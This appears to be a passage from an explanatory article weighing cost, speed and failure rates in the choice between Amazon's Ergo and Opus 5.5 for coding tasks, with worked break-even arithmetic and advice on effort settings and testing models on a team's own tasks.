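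A user whose model is a generation behind, or much cheaper, has more to gain from switching. Better prompting is unlikely to close a gap as large as the one between Ergo and Opus 5.5 on Amazon's internal tasks. If stating the desired behaviour added 8 points to Ergo's score, as it did on average in RealSWE's bug fixes, Ergo would still be 12 points behind, and Opus would presumably improve too. When a task is completely beyond a model, the prompt hardly matters. Kim and colleagues considered adding 19 tasks from DeepSWE to their benchmark, but a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of them even with the original descriptions.

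The cheaper model can still be the better choice. Amazon puts Ergo's average cost at $1.41 per task, and The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) cites the company's claim that this is a tenth of what Opus 5.5 costs, at about 3.5 times the speed. An attempt by Opus would then cost about $14.10. Ergo fails 34.6% of the time and Opus 14.7%, so using Ergo for 100 tasks saves about $1,270 but produces about 20 more failures. Ergo is therefore cheaper overall only if noticing and repairing a failure takes less than about $64 of a programmer's time. That is roughly an hour of work at many salaries, so Opus would be cheaper if each failure took an afternoon to find.

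The tenfold cost difference won't hold for every job. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran both models once on a task that turns a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary, and Ergo cost between a third and a fifth as much as Opus. Ergo's list prices are 25% of Opus's for input and 15% for output, so Ergo can cost a tenth as much only if Opus also uses more tokens, which depends partly on Opus's effort setting.

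Effort is the easiest of the three to change, and it makes sense to raise it one level at a time when a task fails. With a model that answers in a single response, the user should also check that the output limit leaves room for the program after its reasoning. At the list price Bien gives for Opus 5.5, $20 per million output tokens, a request that uses all 128,000 tokens on reasoning costs about $2.56 and returns no code.

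A team can also test two models with the same two prompts on its own tasks, to see whether the better prompt helps both models equally. With 30 tasks and three runs of each combination, that takes 360 attempts. At the prices above, the 180 attempts with Ergo would cost about $250 and the 180 with Opus about $2,500. Even then, the team could detect only very large differences with 30 tasks.
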